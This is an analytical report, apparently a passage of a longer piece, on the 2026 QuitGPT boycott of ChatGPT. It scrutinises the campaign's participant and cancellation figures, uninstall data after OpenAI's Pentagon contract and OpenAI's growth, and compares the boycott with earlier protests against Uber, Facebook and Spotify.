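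People who get ChatGPT from an employer or university have no subscription of their own to cancel. An employee who wants to use another chatbot may have to pay for it, and may break company rules by giving it confidential documents. OpenAI loses no revenue if the employer keeps paying for the account.

Those users can do more by persuading their organisation to change supplier, as students have tried with petitions. But until a university agrees, a student who refuses to use ChatGPT may have to do without a tool that classmates get for free.

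## What do the campaign's figures, from 17,000 to 4.5 million, count?

Most of the people in QuitGPT's published total in February had probably only shared a post. The organisers had about 17,000 sign-ups on their website the same week they reported 700,000 participants, and they did not say how many of those participants had cancelled a subscription. In May they gave a separate estimate of just over 200,000 cancellations, without explaining how they had reached it.

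The total had risen to 1.2 million by 25 February, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum under NickLaing's *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* (2026). On 9 March, Refresher's *ChatGPT isn't your friend or therapist* (2026) put it at over four million.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What people had done, as reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | More than 17,000 | Signed up on the website, having cancelled or planning to | TechRadar |
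| About 11 February | Over 700,000 | Supported the boycott | Futurism (2026) |
| 25 February | Over 1.2 million | "Joined the international boycott" | A commenter, under NickLaing's post |
| 2 March | More than 1.5 million | Cancelled, shared a message or signed up | Farrant |
| First week of March | More than 2.5 million | Cancelled, pledged or shared | FOX 4 |
| 9 March | Over 4 million | Joined the boycott on the website | Refresher |
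| May | 4.5 million | "Formally joined" through social media and the petition | The organisers, to psstpsst |
| 10 June | 4 million | Taken action | Tom's Guide |

The count passed one million before OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract on 27 February, so the campaign was already spreading quickly because of its earlier complaints. The count grew fastest after the contract, rising by about 2.5 million between 2 and 9 March, or some 360,000 a day.

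The count on the website was still four million on 10 June, three months later. Either few people joined in that time or the organisers rarely updated the number. They used round figures such as "2.5M+", so "four million" may also have covered the 4.5 million they gave psstpsst in May. These figures are too rough to show whether the boycott was still growing in the spring.

Old totals also kept circulating. The post by Rutger Bregman that NickLaing shared gave 700,000, but a reader pointed out within an hour that the website now showed 1.2 million. In mid-June, Everything-PR was still reporting 700,000, four months after the figure first appeared.

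### Why were there two such different figures in the same week?

Both figures came from the organisers. In February, Tom's Guide reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to quit their subscriptions and that 700,000 had committed to the boycott. If 17,000 people had signed up, only about one in 40 of those 700,000 had filled in the form on quitgpt.org.

The rest had probably shared something on social media. By 17 February QuitGPT had added the footnote saying that its total covered people who had "shared on social media or joined on quitgpt.org". That would leave about 683,000 from social media, which is believable because one of the campaign's posts had 36 million views, and one share for every 53 views would be enough. It is much harder to believe that sign-ups grew 40-fold in about a day.

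Not even everyone who joined on the website had cancelled. On 26 February another commenter under NickLaing's post noticed that only one of the form's several tick boxes was "I cancelled my subscription", and asked how many people had ticked it. The organisers could presumably have looked this up, but the website showed only the combined total.

QuitGPT's website still had no footnote on 3 February, so reporters who repeated the 700,000 figure in mid-February may not have had one to read. Futurism did mention that people could take part by spreading the word on social media, and it called the 700,000 "supporters", a fair description of people who might only have shared a post.

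### What was the "credible app usage data"?

By early March the organisers had changed their explanation again. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* quoted the website's explanation that the 2.5 million was an estimate based on signatures on the site, social media shares and "credible app usage data". The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* listed the same three sources.

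On 2 March, Farrant did not list app data when describing what the total of 1.5 million included. Some of the million that the organisers added over the next few days may therefore have come from a new way of counting rather than from new participants.

The organisers did not name the data or say how much of the total came from it. They may have meant the estimates of ChatGPT uninstalls that were in the news that week. But the widely reported figure was a percentage increase, and converting it to a number of people requires knowing how many delete the app on a normal day. Some of the people who deleted it that week would have done so anyway. Others were angry about the Pentagon contract but had never heard of QuitGPT, so they can hardly be counted as participants in its campaign.

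Including share counts makes the duplication worse, because one person can share several posts. Someone who signs the form, shares two posts and deletes the app could add four to the total. The organisers did not say whether they had corrected for this.

The campaign's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the Pentagon news, its operator told Axios at the start of March. The participant count rose by about 300,000 between 25 February and 2 March. Both figures can be right, because people can share a post without following the account, but they suggest that most of the new participants had only a slight connection with the campaign.

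### How did the count become millions of cancellations?

Many outlets treated the total as the number of customers OpenAI had lost. In another February article, Tom's Guide described the 700,000 as people who had pledged to cancel their $20 Plus subscriptions. It warned that nobody had independently verified the organisers' numbers, but ended by asking whether "700,000 cancellations" would be enough to affect OpenAI.

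The reports made stronger claims in March. Chakraborty's *ChatGPT Loses 1.5 Million Users Amid Pentagon Deal* presented the whole count as cancelled subscriptions. NDTV's *Over 2.5 Million Users Boycott ChatGPT. Here's Why* reported that 2.5 million people had "already left". The Business Standard wrote that they had left and, in the next sentence, that they had pledged to boycott.

A MediaPost columnist wrote that 2.5 million people had taken action and that 1.5 million of them had cancelled paid subscriptions. The 1.5 million was probably the website's previous total, and the 2.5 million its new one. If 1.5 million subscribers had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 3 per cent of its consumer subscribers, and the organisers would hardly have claimed only 200,000 cancellations two months later.

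Other reports got the timing wrong. Common Dreams wrote that QuitGPT went online shortly after Sam Altman announced the Pentagon deal, when it had launched about a month earlier. Business Today's *OpenAI Pentagon deal triggers backlash* (2026), citing The Times, reported that 1.5 million people signed up to leave after the controversy over the contract. StrongYes (2026) cited Forbes for the claim that 1.5 million had cancelled within two days of the announcement.

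At most about 300,000 of the 1.5 million could have been reacting to the contract, because the count had already reached 1.2 million by 25 February. Some of those 300,000 must have joined in the two days before OpenAI signed it. There is also no sign that most of the 1.5 million cancelled anything.

Bregman and QuitGPT's own organisers also exaggerated. In a Guardian passage quoted by Currier (2026), Bregman wrote on 4 March that QuitGPT was asking people to cancel their subscriptions and that more than a million had "answered the call". By September the organisers were saying that the campaign had "inspired millions of people to delete ChatGPT". Their earlier footnote was more accurate. Farrant and FOX 4 had each mentioned sharing in a single sentence, so the qualification was simple enough for a short report.

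### Did QuitGPT cause 200,000 cancellations?

The organisers' estimate of cancellations is more useful than their total because it counts one specific action. In May they told psstpsst that they had "directly caused" over 200,000 cancellations, and that these had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. In the same answer they claimed a total of 4.5 million people, about 22 for every cancellation.

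If everyone who cancelled had been on the $20 Plus plan, the sums would be:

- 200,000 × $20 × 12 = $48 million a year in lost revenue
- 200,000 ÷ 50 million = 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's consumer subscribers
- $1.5 billion ÷ $48 million = about 31

The lost revenue would be only $19.2 million if they had all been on the $8 Go plan, and the organisers did not say which plans people had left. Both amounts would be lower if some people came back within the year.

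On the organisers' estimate, OpenAI lost $4 million a month. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, imagined 10 million people leaving, of whom 5 per cent had been paying. OpenAI would then lose 500,000 subscriptions and about $10 million a month. Alberto called even that "a rounding error" in OpenAI's business.

They did not explain in the interview how they had counted the 200,000, and Psst.org noted that it had not verified the figure. They may have counted the people who ticked the cancellation box on the form. But if one in 40 participants had kept signing up, the form would have had only about 110,000 sign-ups by May, including people who had not cancelled. For 200,000 people to have ticked the box, participants must have become much more likely to fill in the form after February. That is possible, since the Pentagon contract made many people angry enough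 to do more than share a post.

The organisers may instead have calculated the 200,000 as 5 per cent of their four million total, since roughly 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users pay for it. There is no evidence that they did, but if so, the estimate has very little value, because it assumes that everyone who shared a post also left ChatGPT.

The organisers probably calculated the $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's value, which nobody had observed, by multiplying lost revenue by the ratio of the company's value to its revenue, as Scott Galloway had done. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in February, and Alberto put its revenue in late 2025 at a rate of more than $20 billion a year. If the rate was about $23 billion, the ratio would be about 32, close to the one in the organisers' claim.

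"Directly caused" is also a strong claim. On 28 February a commenter under NickLaing's post reported switching from ChatGPT Plus to Claude's paid plan. The commenter was not especially convinced by Bregman's argument, and attributed the decision to repeated prompts from NickLaing's post, Anthropic's statement and a tweet by Altman. QuitGPT could claim only some of the credit for that cancellation.

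Subscribers also leave for ordinary reasons. If 2 per cent of 50 million subscribers cancelled in a normal month, a million people would leave. A campaign could easily collect 200,000 genuine cancellations over a few months from people who were about to leave anyway. To measure the campaign's effect, the organisers would have to find out how many of them would otherwise have stayed.

### What would make the count better evidence?

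The organisers could start by publishing a separate total for each box on their form, which would take almost no work. They could also remove repeated email addresses from the sign-ups. They have no similar way to match shares or uninstalls to individual people, so it would be better to report those separately than to add them to the sign-ups.

They would then need to check whether people had done what they said. They could pick 1,000 people at random from those who ticked the cancellation box, ask them for OpenAI's confirmation, and contact them again six months later. Suppose 700 could show a confirmation, 600 of those had still not resubscribed, and 400 of the 600 said they would have kept their subscriptions without the campaign. If 200,000 people had ticked the box, this would suggest that QuitGPT had caused about 80,000 lasting cancellations, give or take 6,000 for the size of the sample.

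The result would probably still be too high. People who had gone back to ChatGPT might be embarrassed to reply, and committed supporters might give the campaign more credit than it deserved. Some might hesitate to send account details to a group that says its website has been hacked three or four times. The organisers could reduce that risk by asking an independent researcher to run the survey and delete the confirmations after checking them.

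## Did ChatGPT lose users or money?

ChatGPT has more users and subscribers than it did when QuitGPT began, and OpenAI's annualised revenue has more than doubled. OpenAI may still have lost customers to the boycott, since new customers can outnumber those who leave. Americans deleted the app in unusually large numbers after OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract at the end of February. There is no clear sign of a loss in the four weeks before that, when QuitGPT campaigned mainly over Trump and ICE.

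### 1 to 27 February

These weeks are the best period for measuring the boycott's own effect, because the Pentagon contract had not yet given people another reason to leave, but they also have the least data.

OpenAI said that January and February were on course to be record months for new subscribers. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Kara Lee, 2026) cites estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, that ChatGPT's US downloads rose by 14 per cent on 27 February, the last day before the backlash over the contract. Neither new subscriptions nor downloads measure how many people left.

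Web traffic doesn't show a loss either. Visits to ChatGPT had fallen for two months before the boycott but recovered in January, according to preliminary data that Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February.

ChatGPT's share of Americans' daily chatbot app use fell from 57 per cent in August 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026 and 42 per cent in February, according to Alberto. If these figures all measure the same thing, ChatGPT lost about three percentage points in February, the boycott's first full month. That was only slightly more than its average loss over the previous five months, which was above two points a month.

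Claude, which QuitGPT recommended, was already growing quickly. It ranked 124th in Apple's US App Store on 28 January and rose to roughly the twenties by 22 February, judging from Lee's figures. Alberto wrote that Claude's share of daily users tripled in February and implied that the Pentagon dispute was the reason. But OpenAI didn't sign its contract until 27 February, so most of that growth must have had other causes. QuitGPT may have been one. OpenAI also started showing advertisements and withdrew GPT-4o that month, and either change could have led people to switch to a competitor.

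Card payments would be better evidence than app data because they show who is still paying. The analysis firm Indagari has transaction data on about 28 million US consumers. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported Indagari's figures, which show that Claude's paying customers had increased by about 75 per cent since January. The figures don't show how many of those customers had stopped paying for ChatGPT.

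The lack of a visible effect in February isn't surprising. About 17,000 people had signed up on QuitGPT's website by 10 February. If each had cancelled a $20-a-month Plus subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $340,000 a month. Its average monthly revenue in 2025 was about $1.1 billion, more than 3,000 times as much.

### The first days after the Pentagon contract

From 28 February the changes were much easier to see. The table gives Lee's US figures, each compared with the day before.

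| Measure | Friday 27 Feb | Saturday 28 Feb | Sunday 1 March | Monday 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Not given | +295% | Not given | Not given |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | Not given |
| People using the ChatGPT app | Not given | −13% | −5% | Not given |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Not given | +775% | +100% | +480% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given | More than ChatGPT's |

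The most widely reported number was the 295 per cent rise in uninstalls, which means there were 3.95 times as many on Saturday as on Friday. Lee did not say how many people this was, and the percentage alone doesn't show how many users OpenAI lost. Saturday's total would be 79,000 if 20,000 Americans had deleted the app on Friday, but 395,000 if 100,000 had.

A single day's jump can also mislead if the day before was unusually quiet. Lee also reported that from 28 February to 3 March, average daily uninstalls in the US were three times as high as in the previous 30 days, an increase of 200 per cent. Those 30 days were almost exactly the boycott's first month. If QuitGPT had already pushed up uninstalls in February, the comparison would understate the later jump.

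### What was the "9%" that came before the 295%?

Lee contrasted the 295 per cent with an average "9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days. "DoD" here means day over day, not Department of Defense. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) repeated the 9 per cent figure as the app's typical rate.

A reader could easily think that 9 per cent of users normally deleted ChatGPT each day. At that rate, more than half of them would have gone within eight days. The figure is actually an average of daily percentage changes in the number of uninstalls, and such an average can be well above zero even if the number isn't growing. Suppose uninstalls alternate between 100 and 150 a day:

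| Day | Uninstalls | Change from the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 150 | +50% |
| 3 | 100 | −33% |
| 4 | 150 | +50% |
| 5 | 100 | −33% |

The average change is about +8 per cent, yet there are as many uninstalls on the fifth day as on the first. The rises look bigger than the falls because their percentages are calculated from 100 rather than 150.

If uninstalls had grown by 9 per cent every day for 30 days, they would have multiplied by 13. They much more likely rose on some days and fell on others. Sensor Tower would need to publish the daily changes to show how unusual Saturday was. A rise of 295 per cent would be extraordinary if no other day had exceeded 30 per cent, but less so if rises of 100 per cent were common.

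### Downloads, daily users and reviews

Saturday's 13 per cent fall in downloads followed a 14 per cent rise on Friday, so it only returned ChatGPT to about Thursday's level. For every 100 downloads on Thursday, there were 114 on Friday, 99 on Saturday and 94 on Sunday.

The number of Americans using the app also fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and by another 5 per cent on Sunday. But many people use ChatGPT for work or school, so some would have stopped for the weekend anyway. Compared with the previous week, the fall was only 2 per cent. This comparison is a better guide to how many people had left, but it covers only the first two days.

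Lee reported that visits to ChatGPT's website were 17 per cent lower on Sunday than in the previous week. But the comparison date Lee gave, 23 February, was a Monday. If Lee compared a Sunday with a Monday, much of the fall may just be the difference between a weekend and a working day.

Lee gave one actual count of one-star reviews, so the percentage increases can be converted into approximate numbers. ChatGPT received just over 5,000 on Monday, 480 per cent more than on Sunday. Working backwards through the daily increases gives about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday, so Saturday's 775 per cent increase was only about 380 extra reviews. Monday's total was much larger, but still tiny for an app with tens of millions of American users.

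Claude's US downloads more than doubled in two days. On 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was the most popular app across all phones in the country that day. ChatGPT was still the more widely used chatbot, with a mobile audience that Lee put at 60 times the size of Claude's. It had fewer new downloads because most people who wanted it already had it.

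That difference in size also makes percentage growth misleading. Worldwide, the number of people using ChatGPT's app rose by 3 per cent on that Monday, while the number using Claude's rose by 10 per cent. But because ChatGPT's audience was 60 times larger, it gained about 18 times as many daily users. Most of them were probably just returning after the weekend.

Some of the people who downloaded Claude that weekend must have kept ChatGPT too. According to Alberto, one in five people who use AI chatbots has more than one of the apps installed.

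### Did the losses last?

Uninstalls stayed high for at least two months. Bonifield (2026), in *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*, reported Sensor Tower estimates that uninstalls were up 413 per cent year on year in March and 132 per cent in April.

ChatGPT also had many more users who could delete it. In April, its monthly users were up 78 per cent on a year earlier, according to a copy of the same article on AIChief. If the same proportion of users had deleted the app as in April 2025, uninstalls would also have risen by 78 per cent. They were 2.32 times as high, so the average user was about 30 per cent more likely to delete the app than a year before (2.32 ÷ 1.78 = 1.3).

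The increase was much larger in March. Monthly users had grown by 168 per cent in the year to January, so the growth rate for March was probably between 78 and 168 per cent. On that assumption, the average user was two to three times as likely to delete the app as a year earlier. The backlash was therefore strong in March and had mostly faded by April.

The best evidence that fewer Americans were using ChatGPT comes from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Among the seven leading chatbot apps, ChatGPT's share of daily users fell to 38.7 per cent in March, while Claude's rose from about 4 to 10 per cent. The whole market grew by 5 per cent that month. If ChatGPT's share in February was 42 per cent, as Alberto reported, then its number of daily users fell by about 3 per cent:

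38.7 × 1.05 ÷ 42 = 0.97

ChatGPT's daily users had already been falling since September, but by only about 1 per cent a month. The decline sped up in March, most likely because of the reaction to the Pentagon contract, though Apptopia blamed increased competition. The two explanations overlap, because the dispute introduced many people to Claude.

ChatGPT's downloads were 8 per cent higher in March than in February, according to Apptopia. But March is three days longer, so downloads per day fell by about 2 per cent.

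### Where did "almost 600%" come from?

In May, QuitGPT's organisers told psstpsst that uninstalls had increased by "almost 600%" right after the Pentagon deal. They gave no source, and Psst.org said it had not verified the figure. A 600 per cent increase would mean seven times as many uninstalls, which doesn't match Lee's figures for the first four days or Bonifield's for March and April.

The organisers may have doubled 295, which gives 590. They may also have confused uninstalls with one-star reviews, which rose by 775 per cent on one day and 480 per cent on another. The figure could also be a real estimate for a later day, since uninstalls were still rising on 3 March. Without a source for the organisers' figure, 295 per cent is the better number to use, and it already shows that many people were angry.

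### Users and subscribers since February

OpenAI's worldwide totals kept rising:

| Date | People using ChatGPT each week | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | Not given |
| 27 February 2026 | More than 900 million | More than 50 million consumers, plus over 9 million business users |
| 31 July 2026 | More than 1 billion (OpenAI said "active users") | Not given |
| Late September 2026 | More than 1.2 billion | Not given |
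| Early December 2026 | About 1.2 billion | More than 100 million consumers and business users together |

The July figure comes from an AFP report published by CTV News. OpenAI announced the September total at its developer conference, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

On these figures, ChatGPT gained about 25 million weekly users a month between October and February, and about 20 million a month between February and July. Growth may have slowed, but the totals are too heavily rounded to be sure. If it did, the boycott could have contributed. ChatGPT then gained another 200 million weekly users in about two months.

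The totals may also count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) noted that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research double counting of people with several accounts or devices. Double counting distorts growth less than the total, if the amount stays about the same.

These totals are consistent with the American losses in March. Sensor Tower's and Apptopia's figures mainly cover phone apps in the United States, whereas OpenAI counts users worldwide, including those on the website. India, for example, has become one of ChatGPT's largest sources of activity, according to eWeek. OpenAI could lose hundreds of thousands of American users and replace them within days.

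In December OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. February's total was 50 million, but only the December total includes business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*; Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*). Adding February's 9 million business users gives a fairer starting point of 59 million, and an increase of about 70 per cent.

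That is still rapid growth of about 41 million paying customers, roughly 200 times the 200,000 cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers claim to have caused.

### Revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at its current rate, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It was just over $20 billion in late 2025.

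Annualised revenue is an informal measure, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. A company can make the figure look better by basing it on a good month.

But growth has recently stopped. The November figure was about the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below what OpenAI had expected, which implies a target of about $62.5 billion. The figure had grown by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

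The Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, for the halt in revenue growth, and said that customers had not increased their spending. The timing also fits a disappointing model better than a boycott, because OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in the months after the protests and stopped growing half a year later.

Even if the organisers' 200,000 cancellations cost OpenAI $48 million a year, that would be about 0.1 per cent of its current annualised revenue. The gap between its revenue and its target is about 260 times that amount. OpenAI also expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, or about $48 million every nine hours.

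### Why did OpenAI miss its targets?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarised another Wall Street Journal article in April, two months after the Pentagon contract. According to the article, OpenAI had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and several monthly sales targets in 2026. The company was also struggling to retain subscribers.

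The boycott can't explain why ChatGPT missed its target of 1 billion weekly users, which was due at the end of 2025, about a month before QuitGPT existed. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, also gave that deadline, but the Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, described the target as a goal for early 2026. Even with the later deadline, the boycott would have been far too small to account for the shortfall, because ChatGPT was still almost 100 million users short at the end of February, when QuitGPT was claiming 1.2 million participants.

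The missed sales targets are harder to judge, because Bloomberg did not say which months they were for. The boycott came too late to have had much effect on January's sales, but it could have affected March's. The Journal's sources linked the shortfall to Anthropic's success in selling to programmers and businesses, whereas QuitGPT was aimed mostly at individual subscribers. According to Alberto, OpenAI's share of business spending on large language models had fallen from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 40 per cent.

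Some businesses may also have avoided OpenAI for political reasons. But others had long been choosing Claude because it writes better code, and they would have done so without a boycott.

The trend was similar among consumers. Google's Gemini increased its share of the US app market from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent in the year to January 2026, and Grok's share rose from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent, according to Fortune. Grok's growth is especially hard to attribute to people with QuitGPT's politics, since Elon Musk owns it. In February QuitGPT itself cited ChatGPT's falling market share as a reason to think the boycott would work. The decline did make ChatGPT vulnerable, but it also makes it hard to show that the boycott reduced ChatGPT's share further.

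Of the findings in the April report, the high cancellation rate fits QuitGPT best. However, the Journal called it a continuing problem, and OpenAI was already planning for many subscribers to change plans. *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the number of Plus subscribers to fall by 80 per cent and aimed to have 112 million people on the cheaper Go plan. A sharp fall in Plus subscriptions this year would therefore not be evidence of a boycott. Someone who moves from Plus to Go pays OpenAI $12 a month less but is still a customer.

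Politics and competition also combined to draw users away from ChatGPT. Many people first tried Claude in March because of the Pentagon dispute, and some stayed because they liked it. Apptopia reported that Claude's heaviest users averaged 139 minutes a day in the app that month, up from 98 in February. The Next Web noted that the number of paying customers kept growing after the March spike. If a subscriber left ChatGPT over the contract in March but would have returned in April had Claude been worse, both politics and product quality caused the loss.

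### How could someone measure the boycott's effect?

OpenAI could do much of this with its existing records of how many people cancelled each day and on which plan. It has also asked at least some of them why. If cancellations rose sharply in the hours after QuitGPT's most popular Instagram post in early February, and more people than usual gave political reasons, that would be good evidence that the campaign caused the increase. If nothing changed that day, the boycott's early effect was probably very small.

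Outside researchers would need data on individual payments. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, has studied customers who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. But it counted some direct subscriptions as active for up to 400 days unless it saw a cancellation, so someone who quit after a month could still appear to be a customer a year later. YipitData also warned that its results don't show that Claude caused anyone to leave ChatGPT.

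Card data have less of this problem, because monthly payments stop soon after someone cancels. Indagari's 28 million consumers are about a tenth of American adults. If QuitGPT had caused 200,000 cancellations, all in the United States, around 20,000 should appear in a sample that large. Researchers could compare ChatGPT's cancellations with those of other subscription services in the same weeks, to account for general cuts in spending. Other chatbots would make a poor comparison, because people leaving ChatGPT were joining them.

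Neither kind of data would separate the effect of QuitGPT from that of the Pentagon contract after 27 February. To do that, researchers would have to ask former subscribers whether they had heard of the campaign before they cancelled. Even that might not be enough, because many people learned about the contract from QuitGPT's posts and may not know whether they would have cancelled without them.

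An experiment would show more clearly whether future campaigning leads people to cancel. QuitGPT could choose 50 of 100 similar cities at random, advertise only in those, and ask a card-data company to compare cancellations. If 2.3 per cent of subscribers cancelled in the cities with advertisements and 2 per cent in the others, the campaign would have persuaded about three extra subscribers in every thousand to cancel. Posts shared between cities would make the effect look smaller than it was, so the organisers would have to keep the advertisements off their national Instagram account until the experiment ended.

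## How does QuitGPT compare with earlier boycotts of technology companies?

Two earlier boycotts achieved their aims within a week. Uber's chief executive left Trump's business advisory council in 2017, and Disney put the comedian Jimmy Kimmel back on television in 2025. Protests against Facebook and Spotify achieved much less, and both companies kept growing. Tesla probably lost a larger share of its sales than the other companies, but Elon Musk did not give up politics. QuitGPT most resembles the Uber boycott, because both concerned an executive's ties to Trump and sent customers to a close competitor.

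### DeleteUber, 2017

On 27 January 2017 Trump barred travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. Taxi drivers went on strike at John F. Kennedy airport in New York the next day, but Uber kept operating there and switched off surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high. Business Insider reported that customers accused the company of profiting from the strike and supporting the ban. The first accusation was weak, since Uber earned less per ride without surge pricing, though cheap rides can still undermine a strike. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, also sat on Trump's advisory council, and his resignation from it became the protest's clearest demand.

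Kalanick first tried to keep his seat on President Trump's advisory council. He criticised the ban, announced a fund and promised to use his position to "stand up for what's right", according to Engadget's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick leaves Trump's advisory council (updated)* (2017). He resigned on 2 February, five days after the strike, following what *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Leaves President Trump’s Advisory Council* (Shen, 2017) called a barrage of criticism.

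Some of that criticism came from Uber's own employees, who had circulated a 25-page document called "Letters to Travis" about how Kalanick's role on the council affected them. Greg Brockman also decided not to make a second gift to Leading the Future after his own staff complained.

About 200,000 people left Uber during the #DeleteUber protest (Shen, 2017, *200,000 Users Have Left Uber in the #DeleteUber Protest*), or about 0.5 per cent of its roughly 40 million monthly riders. QuitGPT's organisers claim to have caused about the same number of cancellations, which would be 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT's consumer subscribers in February.

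Uber's number is much more reliable, because the company could see which accounts had closed. *Uber Is Making It Easier to Delete the App* (Rahim, 2017) reports that the company simplified deletion during the protest. Two years later, while preparing to go public, Uber told investors that "hundreds of thousands of consumers" had stopped using it within days. OpenAI may have to make a similar disclosure if it goes public and considers the boycott important enough.

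Uber's long-term loss of business is harder to estimate. Its share of the American ride-hailing market fell from 78 to 67 per cent in the two years to February 2019, according to Donnelly, a blogger citing The Wall Street Journal. But soon after the boycott a former employee, Susan Fowler, published damaging allegations about the company, and Lyft was expanding anyway. Uber also remained ahead of Lyft by more than $9 billion in revenue and at least 60 million users, according to *Uber’s IPO Filing Shows How Much of a Lead It Has* (Abril, 2019).

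Elon Musk sat on the same council as Kalanick, stayed on it and explained why, and Tesla faced no comparable boycott at the time. Kalanick's seat would probably have attracted much less attention without the airport strike, and Brockman's donation might also have attracted much less without the killings in Minneapolis.

### DeleteFacebook, 2018

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Brian Acton, who had become a billionaire by selling WhatsApp to Facebook, wrote on Twitter that it was time to delete Facebook.

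The protest had no central organisers and no agreed demand that Facebook could have met to end it. Some people wanted stricter privacy rules, some wanted Mark Zuckerberg to resign, and others only wanted to leave.

A few months later, 26 per cent of American Facebook users told the Pew Research Center that they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year. Yet the number of daily users in the United States and Canada hardly changed, going from 184 million at the end of 2017 to 186 million a year later, according to Facebook's own results. Many of those who deleted the app must have reinstalled it or used the website instead. Since deleting an app is often temporary, there is good reason to be careful with the reports of ChatGPT uninstalls in March 2026.

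Facebook lost about four million daily users in Europe between the spring and autumn of 2018. But a European privacy law took effect that May, and Facebook had to ask people to review their settings, which may have prompted some to leave.

Facebook responded to the scandal by limiting the data that outside apps could collect and making its privacy settings easier to find. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion fine to the US Federal Trade Commission. Politicians and regulators probably worried the company much more than the people who deleted their accounts did.

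### Stop Hate for Profit, 2020

The next large campaign against Facebook targeted its advertisers. In June 2020, civil rights organisations including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook throughout July. They wanted Facebook to do more about hate speech and made ten demands, including independent audits, refunds for some advertisers and a senior executive with civil rights expertise.

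Targeting advertisers was clever, because one large company that stops advertising can cost Facebook far more than one user who leaves. More than 1,000 companies joined the boycott, including Unilever, Starbucks and Verizon. Facebook's share price fell by about 8 per cent on the day Unilever joined.

But Facebook had more than eight million advertisers, so fewer than one in 7,000 were boycotting it. Its 100 largest advertisers brought in only 16 per cent of its revenue, and not all of them took part. Its share price recovered within two weeks, and revenue for July to September was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier.

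The pandemic makes this result harder to interpret. Many companies were cutting their advertising in 2020 anyway, so they gave up little by pausing for a month and gained good publicity. Meanwhile, small businesses that had moved online were buying more advertisements. Facebook's revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to see in its results.

Zuckerberg reportedly told employees that the advertisers would be back soon enough. Most had promised to leave for only a month, so he had little reason to give in. The boycott did not force Facebook to accept the full list of demands, but it may have contributed to two later changes. Facebook hired a vice-president of civil rights, which met part of one demand, and in October it banned Holocaust denial, a ban the Anti-Defamation League had wanted for years.

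Universities and employers that pay for ChatGPT are QuitGPT's closest equivalent to advertisers. The Edinburgh petition has the same weakness as Stop Hate for Profit, because OpenAI has many other large customers.

### Spotify, 2022 and 2025

In January 2022 the singer Neil Young told Spotify to choose between him and Joe Rogan, whose podcast had featured false claims about Covid vaccines. Spotify kept Rogan and removed Young's music at his request. Joni Mitchell and several other musicians left too, and many listeners said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

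Spotify could have met the demand quickly, but doing so would have been expensive because it had reportedly paid at least $200 million for exclusive rights to Rogan's podcast. Instead, the company published its content rules and added advisory notices to podcasts about Covid.

Spotify's paying subscribers rose from 180 million to 182 million in the first three months of 2022, even though the company lost about 1.5 million when it stopped operating in Russia. As with ChatGPT, new subscriptions may have hidden cancellations made in protest.

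Young put his music back on Spotify in 2024. By then, competing services also carried Rogan's podcast, and Young said he could not leave all of them. Someone who left ChatGPT over military work could face the same problem, because Anthropic and Google also work for the Pentagon.

Spotify faced two more protests in 2025. In June, an investment firm belonging to Daniel Ek, Spotify's co-founder and chief executive, led a €600 million investment in Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and AI software. Several bands removed their music in protest, including King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and later Massive Attack. In the autumn, people objected to advertisements on Spotify that encouraged listeners to join ICE. Indivisible, which later joined QuitGPT's campaign against Leading the Future, asked subscribers to cancel until Spotify dropped the ads.

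These complaints closely resembled QuitGPT's. Ek had invested his own money rather than Spotify's, just as Brockman had made a personal donation, and both companies had helped ICE recruit. Spotify's connection to ICE was arguably more direct, since it broadcast the agency's recruitment ads.

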